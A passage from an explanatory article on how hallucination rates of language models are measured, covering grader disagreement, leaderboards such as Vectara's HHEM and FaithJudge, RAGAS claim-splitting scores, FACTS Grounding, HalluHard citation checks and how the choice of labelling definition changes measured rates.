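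Random flips make detectors look worse than they are. The judge with examples was right on 73.8% of the answers. If 15% of the test labels flip, it should appear to be right on

$$0.738\times 0.85+0.262\times 0.15\approx 67\%$$

Chen and colleagues measured 66%. Minority labels did less damage, probably because graders tend to disagree about hard answers. Detectors often misjudge those answers, so changing a label can make an apparent mistake count as a success.

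Wrong labels did less harm in training than in testing. On clean test labels, the trained model scored 0.663 after training on clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 after training on the four noisy sets. The test had only 645 answers, so differences this small could be due to chance. In these results, random flips did about as much damage as noise that depends on the answer, which the article's introduction singles out as especially harmful. The score of the judge with examples barely changed, since it used only three labelled answers.

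### Careless errors and ambiguous cases

These experiments treat the majority label as right and every other label as noise. That is reasonable when a grader has missed something. In one RAGTruth article, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew. The answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the graders marked nothing. Another answer changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe. Both are clear errors, and a second or third grader might well catch them.

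In other cases, careful graders can disagree because the rules or the language leave room for it:

- *Reasonable inference.* A source says that a company will "pick, pack, ship, and provide customer service" for products, and the answer is that it handles fulfilment logistics. TRIVIA+'s guidelines call this supported, because graders may draw conclusions from the source. RAGTruth has a category for inferred details that the source can't verify, so a strict grader there might hesitate.
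- *Common knowledge.* An article quotes "Docter" on the film *Toy Story 5*, and the answer calls him Pete Docter, the chief creative officer of Pixar. TRIVIA+'s graders may look up general terms and concepts but not facts about particular people, so the right label is Not Mentioned. Many readers would see nothing wrong with the answer.
- *Vague wording.* According to one source, a certain country is the easiest place from which to enter another. The answer calls it a "common route". RAGTruth's graders accepted this, but Yu and colleagues marked it as baseless. People do tend to take the easiest route, but the source doesn't say how many took this one.

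TRIVIA+'s graders must choose the stricter label when two seem equally suitable. This rule settles the label without resolving the underlying disagreement, and it raises the hallucination rate because some ambiguous sentences then count as hallucinations.

Adding more graders doesn't remove ambiguity either. If 60% of competent graders would accept "common route", a panel of three would accept it by majority about 65% of the time. A much larger panel would nearly always accept it, but its single label wouldn't show that about 40% disagreed. Publishing individual labels, or tags like RAGTruth's, lets users see which cases are disputed.

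Ambiguity also affects how to interpret the relabelling of RAGTruth. Of the 3,540 spans that Yu and colleagues added, 25% were numerical or logical inconsistencies, 8% came from the model's prior knowledge, like the name John Doe, 39% were unsupported generalisations, like "common route", and 18% were inferences stated as fact. The last two types make up more than half of the new spans. They include some plain errors, such as a claim that reverses a source's legal reasoning, but the label often depends on how strict the grader is. The 1.68-fold increase therefore combines corrected oversights with a stricter standard, and the published categories don't show how much is due to each.

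### When nearly every answer gets a high rating

Selecting likely errors, as Chen and colleagues did, gives graders plenty of hallucinations to label. A study of a system in daily use can have too few. If nearly all answers are faithful, most ratings are at the top of the scale, which statisticians call a *ceiling effect*.

Suppose two graders rate 100 answers from 1 to 5. Each gives 90 answers a 5 and ten answers a 4, and three answers get a 4 from both. Their average rating is 4.9, and they agree on 86 answers. But the correlation between their ratings is 0.22, because it depends almost entirely on which few answers each grader marked down. Kappa is also 0.22, because it falls when hallucinations are rare.

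In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied a question-answering system for the Danish National Encyclopedia that declines to answer when it finds no relevant article. Three human graders rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, relevance and the quality of the retrieved articles, and a language model judge rated the same answers. The judge's ratings differed from the graders' by about 0.2 points on average, but the correlation between them was 0.59 for faithfulness, the lowest of the three criteria.

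A ceiling effect would produce small differences with a moderate correlation. The judge's ratings of real users' answered questions, averaged over faithfulness and relevance, were between 4.3 and 4.4, which left little room for higher scores. The correlation of 0.59 is therefore only weak evidence against the judge. The average difference of 0.2 is also weak evidence in its favour, because a judge that gave every answer a 5 would come close on average too. A better test would add answers with known errors, but the share of errors in that test would not measure the system's own error rate.

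### How often studies report agreement

RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ come with published agreement figures. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) looked at how often papers report such figures. They searched 12,418 papers from major language technology venues between 2019 and 2024, and examined 61 that had people evaluate hallucinations. These papers contained 64 evaluations, nearly half of them on summarisation.

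| Agreement between graders | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| High | 20 |
| Medium | 15 |
| Low | 2 |
| Not reported | 27 |

Only two of the 37 evaluations that reported a level of agreement had low agreement. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers who found poor agreement may have chosen not to report it, so the true share could be higher. Of the 27 evaluations without a figure, one used a single grader per answer and seven didn't give the number of graders. The other 19 could have reported agreement. If none of those 19 had low agreement, the share across these 56 evaluations would be 4% (2 of 56), and if all 19 did, it would be 38% (21 of 56). The published figures are not enough to narrow this range.

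The survey also checked for ten key details, including the definition of hallucination, the number of graders, their instructions and their pay. Only eight evaluations gave all ten, and 14 gave fewer than half. Five didn't define hallucination. For 11, it was unclear what the graders had compared the answers with, so a reader can't tell whether the rates from those evaluations measure faithfulness or correctness. Papers at the two most prestigious conferences left out details more often than the others.

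One team member read each paper and two authors later rechecked all the entries, but the survey has no agreement figure of its own. The team chose the papers that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation most often, so reporting may be worse in papers where human evaluation was a side issue.

Only six of the evaluations published examples of how graders should label particular cases. Without examples, another team can't know whether a phrase like "common route" would have counted as a hallucination.

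## Leaderboards and toolkits scored by models

Careful labelling by people, as in TRIVIA+, costs too much for a leaderboard that compares a hundred models on thousands of documents, or for a developer who wants a new score after every change to a system. Leaderboards and developers therefore usually have a model label the answers. The reported hallucination rate then depends partly on which model they use and on choices such as the cutoff between a sound answer and a hallucinated one.

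### A classifier and a threshold

Vectara, which sells software for building grounded systems, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Each language model on it summarises the same articles and is told to use only the text provided. The company's classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary against its article from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

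Tamber, Bao and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at Vectara, describe the original leaderboard in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). It used about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia, with a median length of 217 words. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of most models it grades. Vectara keeps most details of its training confidential but says that the data included part of RAGTruth.

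Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025) covers more than 130 models, and the best ones have similar hallucination rates. If a model's true rate is 2%, a sample of 1,000 articles will typically give anything from about 1% to 3%, so small differences in rank mean little. The leaderboard uses the classifier HHEM-2.1 and keeps results from the earlier HHEM-1.0 on a separate page, because a new classifier can change a model's measured rate even if the model stays the same.

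In late 2025, Vectara launched a new leaderboard with 7,731 articles, which it keeps private. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are difficult; one example is a technical manual's account of how a chip starts up. The instructions forbid inferences and outside knowledge and limit each summary to 20% of the article's length. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate but reports coverage as an answer rate. Its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

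At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Newer versions of most of these models have since come out. The rates were much higher than on the old leaderboard, as Vectara had intended. The articles and instructions had changed, so the higher rates don't show that models had become worse.

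A ten-point gap is too large to be chance with this many articles, since the sampling error on Flash-Lite's 3.3% is only about 0.4 points either way. But the gap could come from the classifier as well as from the models. Models that reason at length may draw more inferences, and HHEM may penalise even sound inferences. Vectara's announcement includes no human labels for the new articles, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap human graders would confirm.

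The threshold matters too. Suppose two invented models each summarise 100 articles, and we count the summaries that score below three possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Model A, hallucinated | Model B, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 25 |

Model B looks better at a threshold of 0.5 and much worse at 0.8, because the classifier scores many of its summaries between the two. A hospital might prefer 0.8, since it would rather check some sound summaries than miss an error. A company that deletes flagged answers automatically might prefer 0.3. A sensible way to choose is to have people label a sample and count the false positives and false negatives at each threshold. Vectara doesn't explain in its announcement why it uses 0.5.

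### HHEM against human labels

Tamber and colleagues compared HHEM and several language model judges with graders' labels in four collections. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. The judges' instructions came from RAGAS and FACTS Grounding, both described below.

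| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 77% | 64% | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, RAGAS instructions | 76% | 76% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, FACTS Grounding instructions | 82% | 83% | 76% | 66% |
| o3-mini, FACTS Grounding instructions | 82% | 80% | 69% | 69% |

HHEM did best on AggreFact, whose summaries come from models older than ChatGPT. It scored only 64% on RAGTruth's summaries, even though Vectara had trained it on another part of RAGTruth. It was barely better than guessing on FaithBench, but that test is unfair to it for a reason explained below.

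A classifier can also have high precision and still give a badly wrong hallucination rate. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* (2026) lists results on a relabelled version of RAGTruth. A detector listed only as "Vectara" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9%. All of its flags were right, but it missed most of the hallucinations, so a rate based on its flags would be about a quarter of the rate based on the human labels.

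Tamber and colleagues also split each summary into claims and gave them to HHEM one at a time. HHEM's balanced accuracy rose from 53% to 67% on FaithBench but fell from 69% to 61% on TofuEval, a collection that includes summaries of meetings. Splitting makes a small error easier to find but also gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 3% of sound claims, and one flag is enough to fail a summary, then a sound summary of ten claims has a 26% chance of failing.

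### A judge that sees labelled examples

FaithBench contains 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The articles were chosen because automatic detectors often disagreed about their summaries. HHEM was one of those detectors, so the selection favoured articles that were difficult for it.

The graders could call a hallucination *unwanted*, *benign* or *questionable*. A benign hallucination isn't in the article but is true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept, such as the words "in France" added to a story about Paris. A questionable one is a borderline case that people might classify differently. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its graders chose.

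| Label | Summaries | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 53% |
| Questionable | 67 | 62% |
| Benign | 84 | 73% |
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 100% |

The hallucination rate is therefore 53%, 62% or 73%, depending on which labels count. These rates aren't typical of the ten models, because the articles were unusually hard to judge. The graders didn't always agree, especially on the benign and questionable labels, where agreement was low, and Tamber and colleagues noticed that some labels were wrong. They left the benign and questionable summaries out of their accuracy tests. This removed a fifth of the collection, probably the most disputed fifth, so accuracy on FaithBench would likely be lower if all 750 summaries were included.

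FaithJudge, their own method, gives a language model judge some of these labels. When the judge assesses a new summary, its instructions include other models' summaries of the same article, with the graders' labels showing which words were hallucinated, which part of the article they relate to and how serious each hallucination is. To test the method, the team gave the judge nine labelled summaries of an article and asked it to assess the tenth.

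With the examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 69% with the best instructions that had no examples. It flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries (81%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87%). Models that summarise the same article may well get the same sentence wrong, so an error marked in one summary can help in finding errors in another.

FaithJudge still undercounts hallucinations, flagging 58% of the 599 summaries in the test while the graders flagged 66%. As the team added more examples, FaithJudge flagged more summaries, catching more hallucinations but also raising slightly more false alarms.

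FaithJudge's main drawback is that it needs human labels for every article it uses. A company can't apply it to its own documents until people have graded several answers about each one. The test also doesn't show how well old examples help with new models. All ten summaries of an article came from models of about the same period, and a later model may make new kinds of errors.

Tamber and colleagues then compared the graders' ranking of the ten models with the rankings from FaithJudge and Vectara's original leaderboard. When all three kinds of hallucination counted, FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the graders (Kendall's tau of 0.73), and the leaderboard ordered 16 differently (0.29). FaithJudge had an advantage because it had seen the graders' labels for the other summaries of each article. The graders' own ranking also changed with the kind of hallucination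 counted.

The team now uses FaithJudge to run a second leaderboard, which adds questions, news articles and business data from RAGTruth. It uses only sources for which at least one of RAGTruth's original answers was hallucinated. This leaderboard counts a response that fails to do the task as hallucinated, whereas Vectara's other leaderboard leaves refusals out.

*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates for 12 models, from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the second-lowest rate, 6.65%. All 12 rates are consistent with 511 responses per model, which would mean 32 hallucinated responses for Flash and 34 for Pro, too small a difference to justify preferring one to the other.

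### Scoring an answer by its claims

HHEM and FaithJudge decide whether a whole summary is hallucinated. RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating grounded systems, instead gives partial credit. A language model splits the answer into claims and then decides whether the retrieved passages support each one. The faithfulness score is

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

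Consider again the company whose annual report gives revenue of €380 million for 2024 and €412 million for 2025 and never mentions Poland. A system answers: "Revenue rose from €380 million in 2024 to €412 million in 2025, thanks to strong sales in Poland." The model might split this into four claims:

1. Revenue in 2024 was €380 million.
2. Revenue in 2025 was €412 million.
3. Revenue rose in 2025.
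4. Strong sales in Poland caused the rise.

The report supports the first three, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75. But the model could have split the answer in other ways:

| Split | Supported claims | All claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four claims above | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Claim 4 divided into "sales in Poland were strong" and "they caused the rise" | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Claims 1 to 3 combined into one | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
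| The whole sentence as one claim | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row shows the same answer with the same error. Splitting the supported part into more statements raises the score, and splitting the unsupported part into more statements lowers it. Two RAGAS scores are therefore comparable only if the same model split both sets of answers with the same instructions. Even then, a system can raise its score by adding obvious statements that the source supports.

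The formula gives no score for an answer without claims. If the system replies that it can't find the figure, the model may extract nothing to check, and zero divided by zero is undefined. An answer also has no score if the judge times out. If 20 of 100 answers have no score and the other 80 average 0.90, the overall average is 0.90 with the 20 left out, 0.72 with them counted as zero, and 0.92 with them counted as fully faithful. Whichever rule the developer chooses, readers need to know how many scores are missing, just as they need the coverage to interpret a hallucination rate.

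### RAGAS scores against graders' scores

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, which compares many retrieval set-ups, used RAGAS with GPT-5.1 as the judge. To check the scores, two people experienced in evaluating such systems rated 50 answers for faithfulness from 0 to 1, without seeing each other's ratings or the RAGAS scores.

| | The two graders | First grader and RAGAS |
|---|---|---|
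| Correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Scores within 0.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Scores within 0.2 | 96% | 86% |
| Average difference | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The correlation between RAGAS and the second grader was 0.77. The average scores were also close, at 0.76 for RAGAS and 0.75 and 0.70 for the graders, which a high correlation alone wouldn't guarantee. This is good agreement for an automatic score, but the sample had only 50 answers, so the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.83 is wide, from about 0.72 to 0.90. The researchers consider the sample too small to show that RAGAS ranks their 122 set-ups correctly.

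They also report a kappa of 0.92 between RAGAS and the first grader after dividing the answers at a score of 0.5. That suggests only one or two disagreements among the 50 answers. But an answer with a score of 0.6 passes this threshold even though 40% of its claims are unsupported. Counting the answers that contain any hallucination requires a threshold just below 1, where agreement could be much lower.

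*LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (October 2026) reports 96% agreement with human annotations for a RAGAS-style faithfulness check of Romanian answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro. How impressive this raw agreement is depends on what share of the answers the annotators marked as faithful.

Agreement is weaker on harder material. In the tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o with the RAGAS instructions had a balanced accuracy of about 76% on three collections but 65% on FaithBench. The best judge also changed with the collection. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate than GPT-4o on RAGTruth's summaries (80% against 76%) but less accurate on FaithBench (59% against 65%). These percentages can't be compared directly with a correlation of 0.83, but the material probably explains part of the difference. The 50 answers were written for questions that have short factual answers, while FaithBench's summaries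 were chosen because they are hard to judge.

Replacing the judge changes individual scores considerably. On 80 answers, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar average scores (0.88 and 0.86), but only 66% of their scores were within 0.1 of each other. On another 220 answers, the correlation between GPT-5.1's and Claude Opus 4.7's scores was 0.44, well below GPT-5.1's correlation with either grader on the 50 answers.

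The order of the four main set-ups stayed the same after the change from GPT-5.1 to Claude Sonnet. The order of similar set-ups was less stable. Two language model annotators compared pairs of answers from 12 of them, mostly from set-ups with nearly equal RAGAS scores. They called 79% of the comparisons ties, and their ranking had a correlation of −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. With only 12 set-ups, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but it gives developers no reason to trust RAGAS when the scores are close.

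Instructions to the system being tested can also change its score. When the researchers asked for one short sentence, answers averaged 0.82. When they asked for detail, answers were six times as long and averaged 0.64, but the detailed answers scored higher after a statistical adjustment for length. In a separate test, the instructions also told the model to cite a passage for each claim and to admit when the passages were insufficient. Longer answers then scored higher even without the adjustment, and one set-up's score rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Some of that gain may be a real improvement in faithfulness, but a comparison between two vendors would be misleading if only one had used such instructions.

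### Several judges and a rule against evasion

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests long answers. Each answer must follow a user's request and stay within a document supplied with the request. The benchmark also has a rule against evasive answers.

In the original scoring (Google DeepMind, 2024), three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) first decide whether a response properly addresses the request. A response that doesn't is ineligible and fails, even if everything in it is true. The judges then decide whether the eligible responses are grounded in the document. The final score is the average over all judges and 1,719 examples.

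Suppose the judges find that 92 of a model's 100 responses are faithful, but 12 of those 92 avoid the question. The score is then 80%. The missing 20% combines 8 unfaithful responses with 12 evasive ones, so it isn't a hallucination rate. This score measures usefulness better than a rate that ignores refusals, but a reader who wants to know how often the model invents something needs separate figures for the two kinds of failure.

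In December 2025 the benchmark became part of a larger suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines four tests, Grounding, Search, Parametric and Multimodal, and its FACTS Score is their average accuracy. Parametric tests what a model can answer without a source. An eight-point gain on that test raises the FACTS Score by two points, even if the model is no more faithful to documents. For a grounded system, the relevant result is Grounding, which the leaderboard lists separately.

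According to Google DeepMind (2025), the suite has 3,513 public examples and a private set held by Kaggle, a company that hosts data science competitions. Kaggle also runs the tests. Private examples make it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but outsiders cannot check the judges' decisions on them.

Tamber and colleagues' results give some idea of how well the FACTS instructions work. With them, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 83% on three collections and 66% on FaithBench. A panel of judges might do better than one, but not always. When the team combined four judges in FaithJudge by majority vote, the panel reached 80% on FaithBench, below the 84% that o3-mini had reached alone, because the weaker judges outvoted it too often.

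### Judges and their own model family

One reason for using judges from three companies is *self-preference*, the tendency of a judge to favour answers from its own model or family. Averaging the judges' scores reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If each judge adds three points to the score of its own company's models, those models gain one point in the average, while models from companies without a judge gain nothing.

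The evidence here doesn't suggest that judges strongly favor their own responses. In a test of FaithJudge with different judges, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both found the fewest hallucinations in Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 29 in o3-mini's responses and 31 in its own. At TREC, GPT-4o also rated another model's answers above its own.

But a judge can favour its own answers and still rank a better model first. To detect that, two judges need to score answers from both of their models. Here is an invented example:

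| | Answers by X | Answers by Y |
|---|---|---|
| X as judge | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Y as judge | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both judges score X's answers higher than Y's, so the ranking doesn't reveal any self-preference. But X's lead is 0.06 when X is the judge and only 0.02 when Y is. The 0.04 difference is the combined self-preference of the two judges. Human labels would show how much comes from each judge.

The study of retrieval set-ups did not use this design. GPT-5.1 wrote and judged all the answers, so any self-preference should affect every set-up similarly, but it could still inflate the scores overall. The researchers attribute RAGAS's slightly higher average, compared with the graders, to self-preference. That is possible, but the gap between RAGAS and the first grader was only 0.02, while the graders differed from each other by 0.04. GPT-5.1 may also judge every model's answers leniently, and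 a test with answers from only one model can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Checking what the cited pages contain

In all these methods the judge receives the source, but when a model searches the web and cites what it finds, the judge has to find the source first. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests such answers with 950 opening questions on law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools. The model must cite a source for each factual claim. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

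For the first three subjects, the team used 100 conversations each and checked up to five claims per answer:

1. A language model extracts claims that have a citation.
2. The judge, GPT-5-mini, searches the web in up to five rounds and downloads the full text of likely sources, including PDFs.
3. Software selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim is hallucinated.

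One hallucinated claim is that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation is real, but the cited paper says the answers should not change over time. An earlier checker called SAFE uses only the short excerpts that a search engine returns, so it can easily miss such an error.

A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and a legal claim fails if the citation gives the wrong year, even when the case supports it. The judge checks only claims with citations, so a model could lower its failure rate by leaving doubtful claims uncited.

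These are the rates for the two models that the team tested both with and without web search:

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
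| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average mixes two units. The programming rate is the share of answers with at least one invented package, function or installation command, while the other rates are shares of claims. Leaving programming out raises GPT-5.2's average with web search from 38% to 46% but hardly changes Opus's.

Web search helped a great deal with research papers and medical guidelines, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus with programming. GPT-5.2 has the lower average without search, while Opus has the lower average with it.

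Search eliminated most invented citations. On research questions, the share of claims whose citation failed the check fell from 39% to 7% for Opus and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. But with search, the cited source still didn't fully support the claim in 30% of cases for Opus and 52% for GPT-5.2. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss most of these errors.

Part of the difference between the models may come from the sources they chose. Opus cited encyclopedias more often, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have described papers it hadn't read in full. That is still a failure by the benchmark's definition, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is worse at reporting a text it can read in full.

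Hallucination rates rose in later answers for every subject except programming. Each model's input includes the whole conversation, with its own earlier mistakes. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the wrong citations in a model's first answer reappeared later. Programming conversations tended to move from a broad request to a narrow problem, which gave the models less opportunity to make things up.

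The hallucination rate also varied with the reasoning setting. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46% of claims with reasoning switched off, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. A single rate listed for "GPT-5.2" on a leaderboard could come from any of these settings.

To validate the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking roughly 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed on whether the source supported the content for 92.5% of claims. The judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. With so few claims, the difference between the judge and the OpenAI model could easily be due to chance.

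As with VeriFact, comparing the judge with a consensus makes it look better than it is. If the students settled each disagreement in favour of one of them, a student agreed with the consensus on about 96% of claims on average. A high failure rate also raises the agreement expected by chance. Without web search, most tested models failed on 75% to 95% of research claims. If 80% of the 120 claims had failed, chance agreement would be 68% and the judge's kappa would be about 0.62.

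GPT-5-mini is the judge, so self-preference could have helped OpenAI's models, but Opus still beat GPT-5.2 with web search. The results include Gemini only without web search because Google's search service returned links that the judge couldn't open.

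## The same answers labelled by two definitions

Studies that report different hallucination rates usually differ in their answers, labellers and definitions all at once. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, kept the answers fixed and varied the labeller and the definition. Automatic labelling of the same 900 answers gave hallucination rates from 19% to 96%, depending on the method, while a human grader's labels gave 45%.

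Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered 300 questions from memory rather than from supplied documents or data. The questions came from the public collections TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite popular misconceptions). Each question has one or more short reference answers, often just a name. Developers of hallucination detectors like such collections because software can label an answer by comparing it with the reference. Valjakka and colleagues wanted to know what these labels measure.

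### Two criteria in one notation

Let *a* be an answer, *C*(*a*) the claims in it and *R* its reference answers. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts the claim. A label of 1 marks a hallucination. The faithfulness criterion is

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c\in C(a): R\not\models c\big]$$

In words, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. For the correctness criterion, let *S*(*c*) mean that *c* gives a specific detail, such as a name or date, and *T*(*c*) that *c* is true. Then

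$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, c\in C(a): (R\models\neg c)\ \text{or}\ (S(c)\ \text{and not}\ T(c))\big]$$

This flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific detail is false.

One question in the study is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The second answer below is a shortened version of a real one, and the others are invented.

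| Answer | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne." | 0 | 0 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria." | 1 | 0 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland." | 1 | 1 |
| "Sydney." | 1 | 1 |

The criteria differ only on the second answer, which is right and adds a true detail. Chatbots often add such details, so the choice of criterion can have a large effect on the measured hallucination rate.

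The graders applied the correctness criterion by comparing each answer with the reference, and they searched the web if the reference wasn't enough to decide. One grader labelled all 900 answers, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 271 of the 300 (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88). Kappa was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.69. Valjakka and colleagues used the first grader's labels as the standard, by which 401 of the 900 answers were hallucinated.

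### Word overlap and entailment

The table pools the paper's counts for the three answering models.

| Method | Hallucination rate | Kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 30% | 0.40 | 63 | 195 |
| BERTScore | 47% | 0.40 | 146 | 123 |
| Entailment model, cutoff 0.5 | 96% | 0.04 | 468 | 6 |
| Entailment model, best cutoff | 52% | 0.32 | 187 | 120 |

ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In its usual form, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The full answer about the Yarra has 19 words and contains the one-word reference, so it scores 2/20, or 0.10. Valjakka and colleagues cite earlier papers that treated answers below 0.3 or 0.5 as hallucinated, and this one would count as hallucinated under either threshold.

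On these 900 answers the best cutoffs were far lower, between 0.03 and 0.07, so a single shared word can be enough for an answer to pass. The false answer "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland" scores 0.33, which helps explain why ROUGE-L missed nearly half of the hallucinated answers. BERTScore, which compares meanings rather than exact words, agreed with the grader no better, but its errors were more evenly split between missed hallucinations and false alarms. Its hallucination rate of 47% is therefore close to the grader's 45%, even though it mislabelled 30% of the answers.

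The entailment model flagged nearly every answer. It tests whether the reference implies the answer, and a reference consisting only of the word "Melbourne" doesn't strictly imply even that the Yarra flows through Melbourne. Part of the model's failure therefore comes from the shortness of the reference, not from details the answers added. Lowering the model's cutoff to 0.01 helped, but that cutoff was chosen using the grader's labels.

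### Changing only the judge's instruction

Seven language model judges labelled the same answers under two instructions. Under the faithfulness instruction, a hallucination was any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and the judges were told not to use outside knowledge. Under the correctness instruction, true details missing from the reference did not count as hallucinations. The rates and kappas below are again calculated from the pooled counts, and the error columns give false positives, then false negatives.

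| Judge | Rate, faithfulness | Kappa | Errors | Rate, correctness | Kappa | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 0.21 | 381 / 4 | 48% | 0.73 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 0.43 | 255 / 15 | 44% | 0.72 | 58 / 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 0.31 | 278 / 48 | 42% | 0.51 | 95 / 122 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58% | 0.52 | 172 / 50 | 42% | 0.65 | 65 / 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 0.47 | 181 / 61 | 35% | 0.57 | 51 / 136 |
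| Llama-3-8B | 57% | 0.29 | 216 / 108 | 19% | 0.32 | 26 / 260 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 0.72 | 84 / 43 | 44% | 0.75 | 54 / 58 |

With the faithfulness instruction, every judge flagged more answers than the grader had. Switching to the correctness instruction nearly halved the share of answers GPT-5.4 flagged, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's share by only five percentage points. Llama-3-8B's agreement with the grader also barely changed, but in its case this was because it stopped flagging sound answers and began to miss hallucinated ones (260 of 401). All seven judges had applied the correctness instruction perfectly to six simple test cases, so a judge can pass a short check like this and still do badly on real answers.

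The correctness instruction was also longer and included a step-by-step decision procedure, which might have helped by itself. To separate the two effects, the team gave GPT-5-mini a short and a structured version of each definition:

| Kappa with the grader | Short | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Most of the difference in the labels came from the definition. GPT-5-mini labelled 30% of the answers differently under the two short versions, which differ by a few lines.

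Another experiment tested whether added details triggered the flags. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted everything except the core answer from 140 answers that both graders had accepted. Two of the deletions went wrong, which left 138. With the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the original answers (53%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23%), so added details caused more than half of the flags on the original answers. Some of the remaining flags may also come from additions, because the people who checked the deletions were not asked whether any additions were left.

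Some flags on accepted answers may be right, even by the correctness criterion. Both graders accepted an answer that correctly says Greek and Roman statues were brightly painted but also describes a technique called "flesh-toning". If the model invented that name, GPT-5-mini was right to flag the answer and both graders missed an error. The team didn't record how often the graders looked things up.

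### Which judge followed the instruction?

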